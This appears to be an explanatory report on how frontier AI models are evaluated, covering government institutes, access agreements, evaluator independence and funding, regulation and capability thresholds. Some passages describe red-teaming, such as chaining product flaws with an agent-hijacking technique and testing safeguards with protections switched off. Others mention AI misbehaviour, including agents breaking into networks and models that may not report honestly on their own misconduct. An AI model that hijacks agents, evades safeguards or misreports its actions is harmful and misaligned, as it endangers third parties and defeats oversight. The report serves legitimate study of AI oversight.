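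The designers of a range with a set number of steps know a way through it because they built one in. The institute worked with the security company SpecterOps on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the network's defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which the institute published in December. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

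The specialists' caveats are as useful as the score. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The institute had turned off a standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a badly configured router gave the models an easier start than intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. But the institute thought that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. Peter Haigh of the NCSC judged that the test marked a significant step up but didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He advised British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

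The need for knowledge is a weaker reason to bring in outside specialists in cyber than in biology or nuclear weapons, because AI companies employ good security engineers. The NCSC also knows how real organisations defend themselves and who attacks them, and it has the standing to tell those organisations what to do. A developer that adds safeguards to its own model still can't prepare a country's hospitals for other companies' models.

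### How the voluntary agreements work

The US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. NIST, its parent agency, said it would work closely with the British institute to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. In May 2026 CAISI, as the US institute was now called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from other agencies could take part, in classified facilities if necessary. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

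These agreements can give evaluators more than an early copy of a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI spent several months testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards, models that did not refuse, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It switched off individual protections so that the testers could examine the others, and it stopped its systems from banning their accounts. The two teams met about once a week. The testers reported weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again.

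No law obliges a company to do any of this, and the institutes can't stop a release, however bad the result. They have influence because their findings are useful to the developer and because of what they tell ministers and the public. Companies therefore have a reason to cooperate, since they get expert testing without giving the institutes a veto. But an institute also has a reason to avoid upsetting a company whose next model it hopes to test.

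### Where the two institutes stand in late 2026

The American centre has lost much of its leadership and public voice. In April 2026 the administration pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, relays a report that White House officials were uneasy about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, left within a few months. The administration has since renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

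A White House executive order in June moved some of the testing to the National Security Agency, putting it in charge of evaluating potential risks. OpenAI wanted the civilian centre to have that job, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Companies that take part in the voluntary testing give federal agencies up to 30 days to test a leading model's cyber abilities before wider release, according to Quartz, and a classified benchmark determines which models qualify. The government completed the testing framework in August. It had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

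By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials cited in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. AP puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Critics quoted in the article fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but outsiders can't check unpublished findings for interference.

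The British institute is in a stronger position, though its access is insecure. It belongs to a government department, and in October the government promised it another £120 million, along with £100 million for a national AI biosecurity laboratory, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute said that month, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it wanted to help the industry agree on good practice and wasn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

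A month earlier, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had relayed reports that the two companies might not let the institute test their newest models. This was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month. In November, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argued that the institute's whole way of working was under threat, because it depends on early access that the institute has no legal power to demand.

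Access did not end entirely. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But the institute published its results about two weeks after the model went on sale. Ministers and the company can use a private warning before release, but everyone else has to wait for the published results. If a company shuts the institute out, the institute can still study models whose parameters anyone can download. AISI has found that recent models of this kind perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so studying them would show the institute roughly what closed models can do in cyber, several months after their release.

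### The costs, and what can reduce them

Few people are qualified to do this work, and institutes compete for them with companies that pay more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with attracting leading technical staff despite its lower salaries. Even so, a government can't quickly train more virologists who also understand language models.

Shared tests can spread scarce expertise further. In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. Under the plan, a developer could test a model once and choose whether to share the results with institutes in several countries, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. This would save each institute from building the same test. But the planned tests covered mathematics, reasoning and coding, where expertise is much easier to find than in virology. Developers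 could also withhold bad results. In addition, Scale AI's main business was supplying training data to AI developers.

Publishing a dangerous test could help an attacker, but keeping it secret prevents outsiders from repeating it or finding its mistakes. Secrecy does at least stop developers from training models to pass. Musheno suggests that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for an auditor to check the work, without giving instructions for causing harm. A second cleared team could grade a sample of the answers without seeing the first team's scores. If the two teams often disagreed, readers would know to distrust the result, even without seeing the questions.

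Difficult tests may also have a short useful life. The British institute expected to use Zero Energy for several months, according to TRT Haber, but models beat it the first time the institute ran it. Each replacement takes more work from the same small group of specialists. They can avoid some of that work by building tests with layers of defences that they can strengthen or replace separately, though a sufficiently capable model would soon beat those as well.

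Specialists who know their field well may also get poor results from a model. A virologist who asks one question, receives a vague answer and gives up has measured her own prompting as much as the model's knowledge. In 2024, OpenAI advised designing tests together with AI experts skilled at elicitation. The developer's own staff can take that role, but they then influence a test meant to inform a judgement about their product. An institute with both subject specialists and elicitation experts can avoid this.

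A US test of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 shows why it helps to combine expertise in conventional cybersecurity and AI agents. By OpenAI's account, a CAISI team with experts in both found two flaws in the product. The team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking an AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A conventional security team might well have stopped when the flaws seemed harmless.

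Joint teams do not reduce the risk from political change. A law could give the American centre a permanent mandate, a protected budget and a duty to publish, but the bills lawmakers had drafted had not passed by May 2026. Developers can reduce their exposure by working with institutes in more than one country, and ten other countries now have bodies similar to the British one. Working across countries is harder for classified subjects. A company that relies on a single cleared agency needs to stay on good terms with that agency's government. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. If such a dispute ended the NNSA's tests, no nonprofit or foreign institute could easily take them over.

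## The case for independent checking, and who pays for it

The argument for independent checking is based on the developer's conflict of interest. The developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides what to publish, and it earns money from the release. This would still be true if it hired every virologist, weapons physicist and security engineer it needed and knew as much as any outsider. The argument doesn't require anyone at the company to be dishonest or incompetent.

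A conflict of interest does more damage when a test involves a lot of judgement, as tests of dangerous capabilities do. Suppose a team could reasonably run a test in five ways, and a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe in each. If the results are independent, there is a 67% chance that it looks safe in at least one. Staff who hope to release the model can then find respectable reasons to prefer that version. They may also search hard for flaws in a test that raised an alarm but accept a reassuring result without rechecking it. Writing the test plan in advance makes it harder to pick a version after seeing the results, but someone still has to interpret any ambiguous ones.

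In October 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the institute that became AISI, he argued that AI companies should not mark their own homework. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, promotes outside audits of frontier developers. Its director of standards, Patricia Paskov, describes evaluation as a cycle of testing and fixing that informs the developer's decision on release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Unless outsiders run some of the tests, the developer controls every part of that cycle. Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators to check specific safety claims and report on them publicly, which would make it harder for a company to publish only the claims that held up.

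Anthropic accepts much of the argument. The company wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but confidentiality keeps it from publishing everything relevant to safety. Anthropic therefore proposes to show the evidence to evaluators, who would give the public their reasoned conclusions. Because people would have to rely on the evaluators' judgment without seeing the evidence, they need to know whose interests the evaluators serve.

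Some critics think independent checking is not enough. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Shakeel Hashim objected in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that the public depended on a company "grading its own homework". He did not claim that the model was dangerous, but he concluded that no frontier developer should decide for itself what to release. An independent evaluator can give a second opinion without any new law, but taking the decision away from the developer would require a government to give someone else the power to stop a release.

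### Auditors, boiler inspectors and bank examiners

Financial audit is the usual comparison. A listed company prepares its own accounts, and an outside firm checks them on behalf of shareholders who can't inspect the books. Nobody treats the company's better knowledge of its business as a reason to skip the audit. The same applies to developers who say they understand their models best. Their knowledge is a good reason for them to do the main assessment, but someone else still needs to check it.

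*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also uses the example of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into a system that now covers everything from cars to medical devices. An industry can evidently create credible inspectors before the state requires it to. But brewers had a strong reason of their own to want strict inspectors, because they could lose their breweries if a boiler exploded, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people with no connection to the company that built it.

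Koivula and Tlaie draw their warning from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen would have risked more than the audit fee by being strict. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and by creating a board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their own auditors, but those auditors work under licences, professional standards, legal liability and regular inspection. The lesson for AI is therefore that evaluators who take a company's money need safeguards like these, and they currently have very few.

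The comparison is weaker for the work itself. Auditors check accounts against detailed rules shared across the profession, but AI evaluators have no agreed rule for how much uplift is too much. Auditors also look mainly at the past year's transactions, while evaluators have to judge what a model might do in untested situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it was very difficult to learn much about other settings from test results.

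Evaluators can come closer to an audit by checking whether a company keeps the commitments in its safety framework. That question has a yes or no answer more often than the question of whether a model is safe. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments OpenAI announced in November 2026 covers whether the company keeps those commitments.

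In bank examination, the bank pays for the oversight but doesn't choose who does it. National banks in the United States pay fees to the federal agency that supervises them, but they can't pick their examiners or refuse them access to their records. At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year, much as embedded evaluators do, but they can also order the bank to change its behaviour. Even with that power, supervisors who had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses did not make it fix them quickly enough before it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners also keep most findings confidential, partly to avoid starting a run on a bank. An AI evaluator who did the same would have little influence, because it can't give orders and relies mainly on publishing what it finds.

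Some of the best evidence on how payment affects an inspector comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and had a second team repeat a sample of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new one they reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. Emissions measurements are also easier to repeat than judgements about a frontier model.

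### How evaluators come to depend on developers

The main objection to independent evaluators is that they may not be independent of the companies whose models they test. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who writes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether it will stop getting work. A nonprofit that charges nothing still has to worry that the company will give its next unreleased model to another evaluator.

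Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio's experience with GPT-6 Astra supports his claim. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. An evaluator can refuse such terms, but the company can then release the model without that evaluation, and the public learns even less.

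METR has applied the argument about incentives to itself, disclosing that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products gave it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Free use is worth a lot of money, as the theft of METR's donated credits showed. Although METR takes no fee, it would face a large bill if a developer stopped donating.

People also move between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many skilled evaluators come from AI companies and may still hold shares that they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work at a company they are now judging. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR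 replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That policy addresses money from the companies but not friendships, former colleagues or shared views. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove many of the people who know how frontier models work, so evaluators usually settle for disclosure and recusal. Apollo Research, for example, takes staff off any evaluation of an organisation in which they have a financial interest.

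The developer may also be able to watch an evaluator at work. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the public can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or results if the evaluator has no privacy. If the tests run on the developer's computers, for example, the developer may be able to read them and train its next model to pass. An evaluator who knows the company can see every query may also hesitate to pursue awkward questions.

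Employees who help evaluators also depend on the company. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators learn less from staff who are afraid, whichever account of the firings is right.

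*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* takes the objection further. It names Apollo Research, METR and the British institute as the leading examples of outside evaluation and argues that such work has ended up helping the companies. An evaluator can help a company even if it reports its results accurately, because the company can mention the evaluator in a launch announcement and let readers assume that it approved the model. METR tried early on to prevent that misunderstanding. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on them consisted of informal pilots and research under a confidentiality agreement. But it posted this disclaimer on an internet forum, so it reached far fewer people than a launch announcement does.

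Outside evaluation can mislead people, but the objection doesn't show that they would be better off without it. If the outsiders withdrew, only the developer's account would be left. Evaluators can reduce the risk by publishing the terms on which they worked, as SecureBio did. A reader who knows that an evaluator had four days instead of 20 can give the result less weight.

### Refusing payment, charging a fee, or selling something else

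METR avoids charging fees by relying on donors. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. The money lets METR turn down work on bad terms, and METR has used unpaid agreements even for assessments that a company wants. It assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

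Donations are hard to rely on, however. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records one grant of about $2.2 million to Apollo. Yet at the end of 2024, Apollo was still looking for donors who would promise at least $1 million a year over the long term, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). Donors can also have interests in AI companies, so readers need to know who the donors are.

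Apollo Research now asks its clients for the market rate, and argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay. It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome, and it doesn't accept grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. One advantage of a fixed fee over a favour is that both sides can write down what the company owes and what the evaluator will do. But the client can still decline to hire the same evaluator next time.

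In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because it expected that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell safety products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents. Its first intended customers are companies at the frontier of building or using such agents, which could include the developers it evaluates. If so, a developer that disliked an evaluation could retaliate by cancelling a software contract, much as Enron could have cancelled Andersen's consulting work. Apollo's published rules on conflicts of interest predate the change and don't mention product sales. The company has since reserved a board seat for a director who is independent of its investors and may put its mission first. Kokotajlo,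 the critic of the companies' bargaining power, was the first to hold it.

Other for-profit evaluators are growing quickly. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do the work of particular industries, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding that August. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, sells a platform for studying the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz thinks its arrangement with OpenAI looks like contract work, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. He also relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal is a sign of independence, but the chance to become very rich by selling to a developer may influence an evaluation company's founders more than a fee would.

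### Accenture and the open letter

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. At that minimum, Anthropic would invest an average of $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its best six months.

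Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. The two companies agreed in December 2025 to run a joint business group, and Accenture helps promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. Neither company's press release on the evaluation work addressed the possible conflict of interest, according to NPR. This tie is more worrying than the evaluation fee because if Faculty found Claude unsafe to use, Accenture, its parent company, would have a harder time selling Claude to clients.

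On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks. According to AFP, the letter sets three minimum conditions: AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with those developers, and no payment or reward should depend on what the evaluator finds.

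Accenture seems to meet the condition on ownership, and neither company has suggested that the fee depends on the findings. But it is hard to see how a joint business group could meet the condition on other business. The letter does not rule out fixed fees, so an evaluator could charge them, as Apollo does, and still comply. Apollo would have a problem only if it sold a significant amount of monitoring software to a developer it was evaluating.

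Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the work is urgent and because Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. The arrangement isn't exclusive. Anthropic has since brought in METR and SecureBio, and Accenture will work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic as an evaluator, but the joint business group would remain. Using several evaluators at once helps more, because it would be embarrassing for Accenture to miss something that METR reported.

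That safeguard could weaken if developers restrict whom their evaluators work for. One proposal under discussion in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The rule would protect trade secrets, but a small evaluator with only one client can't afford to lose that client.

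Anthropic wrote that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted the awkwardness of announcing this alongside a deal to pay Accenture directly. In a pooled system, every developer would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computation, and a separate body would choose the evaluators. No developer could then punish a critical report by withholding the next fee. Developers would still control access, unless the rules required them to admit whichever evaluator the body chose. The body would also need protection from capture, particularly if developers sat on its board.

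### What the rules require

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them. Koivula and Tlaie write that the Act's Code of Practice does require independent assessments in some circumstances, but the Code is voluntary. A developer can sign it to show that it complies with the Act, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did in 2025, or it can refuse and show compliance by other means, as Meta did.

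Developers that sign the Code promise to test their most capable models for severe risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule just when a developer most needs checking. The Code also asks developers to give some independent evaluators free access after release. Evaluators who have free access under a rule have less reason to stay on good terms with the developer to keep that access.

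American law is moving towards audits state by state. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but it can't give early warning about models that come out every few weeks. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills, one creating a framework for "independent verification organisations" and the other a state registry of AI auditors. A registry helps the public see who is doing the auditing, but it doesn't by itself require developers to hire a listed auditor.

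Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed these organisations in 2025. Under its proposal, the government would license private groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026, would bring the idea to the federal level. Fathom helped draft the bill, and OpenAI has said it supports this part of it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the bill would create a market for verification, which would draw engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into a field where developers now have most of the expertise.

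A market could make evaluators less scarce, but it could also reward the lenient ones. If a developer can choose among ten licensed verifiers, the strictest may struggle to find clients, as an honest pollution auditor might have in Gujarat. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also worries that without government oversight, evaluators in a market might start "rubber-stamping" to keep their customers. Licensing protects against this only if the government checks the verifiers' work and withdraws licences from those that do it badly. Kokotajlo wants the law to require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, which would stop developers from satisfying the rule with a four-day test.

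For now, the closest thing the United States has to a national standard is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump presented it on 29 September 2026, and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. The companies pledged to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and does not specify who pays the evaluator, what the evaluator may see or whom it reports to. OpenAI presents its four November assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and in many cases approves the individual members of the teams. The accord gives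 nobody the authority to decide whether assessors working under those conditions are independent.

### Can a few small organisations do the work?

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the largest developers employ thousands of people. Kevin Werbach, who directs a laboratory on accountable AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now".

The difference in size is less of a problem for routine testing than it looks, because checking work usually takes fewer people than doing it. Suppose five developers each release a major model every two months, and each model needs three evaluators for 20 business days. Thirty models a year would take 1,800 person-days, or about eight full-time evaluators. Even if biology, cyberattacks and misbehaviour by the model each needed a separate team, about 25 people would be enough. But they would need to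 be available when each model was ready, and several developers often release models at about the same time.

Embedded evaluation takes many more people. Anthropic gave six METR employees access, and Apollo's team at OpenAI also has six members. A permanent team of six at each of five developers would need 30 people, which is most of METR's staff and would leave few for other research. Adding a second team at each developer to check the first would bring the total to 60. The field could probably find that many people within a few years if funding continued, though it would be competing with the developers to hire them.

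Random sampling can help a small team check a large set of records. If 5% of a company's records show a problem, an evaluator who reads 60 records at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, whether the company has 10,000 records or 10 million. This works only if the company lets the evaluator draw from the full set. It is also impractical for rare events, because an evaluator would have to read about 30,000 records to have the same chance of finding a problem that occurs once in 10,000. Even a single rare event can be serious, such as an agent breaking into another company's network.

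For this reason evaluators increasingly use AI to read the records. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Better models may do this work more reliably, but many of the most capable ones come from the companies under investigation, and an evaluator can't assume that a developer's model will report faithfully on its own misbehaviour. The alternative is to employ many more people. Accenture can do that far more easily than a nonprofit, but it also has the closest commercial ties to a company it is supposed to judge.

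## Whether the warnings arrive in time

Even a well-funded, independent evaluator is little use if its warning comes after the danger. Developers have now issued enough warnings for a rough check of their timing. The warnings seem to have come early in biology, but in cyber and automated AI research they came late or with little time to spare.

### Acting without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 Standard, a set of stronger protections against theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, but its policy at the time required them unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the most important tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need"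 for the higher standard.

The protections were ready because the company had begun work on them earlier. When it released Sonnet 3.7 in February, it judged that the model didn't require ASL-3 but that the next ones might. By May it had classifiers to block a narrow range of weapons information, a system for detecting attempts to get around them, and more than 100 security controls. One of these limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them, and security staff might notice.

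OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company had already said it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. It treated ChatGPT Agent as High although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI added safeguards, including expert review of suspicious requests, according to Fortune (2025).

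ChatGPT Agent's test results were mixed. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that it answered four of ten questions correctly on one biology test, while OpenAI's earlier o3 averaged 1.5. With so few questions, a model no better than o3 would get at least four right about 5% of the time. ChatGPT Agent also avoided a mistake that earlier models tended to make when planning how to acquire a pathogen, but it did about as well as o3 on other tests. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* concludes that the two models performed similarly overall. If so, OpenAI either raised the alarm early for ChatGPT Agent or should already have raised it for o3, which it had released three months before without the High safeguards.

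Later evidence suggests that the warning came early, at least for novices in a laboratory. In Active Site's trial, novices who could use o3 and Opus 4 completed the core tasks no more often than those with only the internet. However, the trial couldn't rule out a modest benefit and didn't include people with more training.

OpenAI used the same precautionary reasoning for GPT-5 in August 2025. It was firmer about GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model it built from GPT-5.5 in 2026, writing that the model's results "met our threshold for High capability". GPT-5.5 came out nine months after ChatGPT Agent, so the precaution may have given the company most of a year of protection before its tests supported a firm conclusion. That conclusion still rests on test results rather than laboratory evidence.

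### Why "cannot rule out" became the usual trigger

Once a model is too capable for cheap tests to rule out danger, a developer may need a long trial to prove that it is dangerous, and developers may release and replace several generations of models before the evidence improves. A policy that required proof of danger before applying the stronger safeguards would leave all of those models without them.

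The usual argument for acting sooner weighs the two possible mistakes against each other. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *L* the expected harm from leaving such a model without safeguards, and *C* the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. If safeguards would prevent the harm, adding them is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*. If the harm is 50 times the cost, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 2%. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said it would be "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT Agent without comprehensive safeguards, even though he couldn't say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause severe harm. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to include them as an example for other developers.

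At such a low probability, most alarms will be false. If ten models each have a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, a developer that protects them all should expect to protect nine or ten unnecessarily. The burden falls mainly on legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers might occasionally interfere with harmless requests. Even a small error rate of 0.5% would interrupt 5,000 out of a million harmless biology conversations (invented figures).

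Adding safeguards as a precaution also makes it harder to learn whether the tests work, because the developer then has less reason to pay for a study of whether the model needed them. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. Knowing whether a model needed its safeguards has much less commercial value once a stronger model replaces it, but researchers would still need to know this to judge whether the warning was correct.

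An early warning can also fail to protect anyone if the safeguards don't work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog about security.

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its alert threshold for cyberattacks. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, cited this as one sign that the industry needed to learn to refuse releases. They also wanted governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds. Passing the alert threshold doesn't by itself show that Google should have withheld the model, because the alert is meant to start preparations. But if companies keep releasing models after alerts, outsiders need to see what preparations they made.

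### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the model's system card, this was again a precaution. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it placed Astra at that level.

The High classification came about seven months before the Critical one, enough time for a company to prepare many safeguards if it began immediately. But the specific warning about Astra came only 25 days before OpenAI confirmed the Critical level, and by then the model already existed. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. The warning changed what OpenAI did, but an earlier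 warning might have let the company put those controls in place before the work began.

Seven months may also overstate the time between High and Critical. If OpenAI raised the alarm early, while GPT-5.3-Codex was still below High, no model reached that level until after February.

Evidence from outside OpenAI also shows that cyber abilities can advance faster than a plan anticipates. The British institute measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would need. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months. In May 2026, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two newer models had exceeded both trends.

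Suppose a developer had set its alert at tasks one-eighth as long as those it considered dangerous. The model's task length would have to double three times to reach the dangerous level, which would take 24 months at the older rate and about 14 at the revised rate. The developer would lose about ten months of notice without changing its test. Two models above the trend line are too few to tell whether progress has permanently accelerated or only jumped once. But a developer that waits for enough models to tell the difference will use up much of the time it hoped to gain.

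### When a test reaches the end of its scale

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced it, defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt them. It fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

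*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. With a four-hour horizon and *k* equal to 1 (an invented value), a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that the horizon is not the length of time a model can run. A model might finish a task in minutes that takes a person all day.

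To estimate *h* well, METR needs tasks that are too hard for the model as well as tasks it can do. METR had too few hard tasks for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If a model solved three of five equally hard tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

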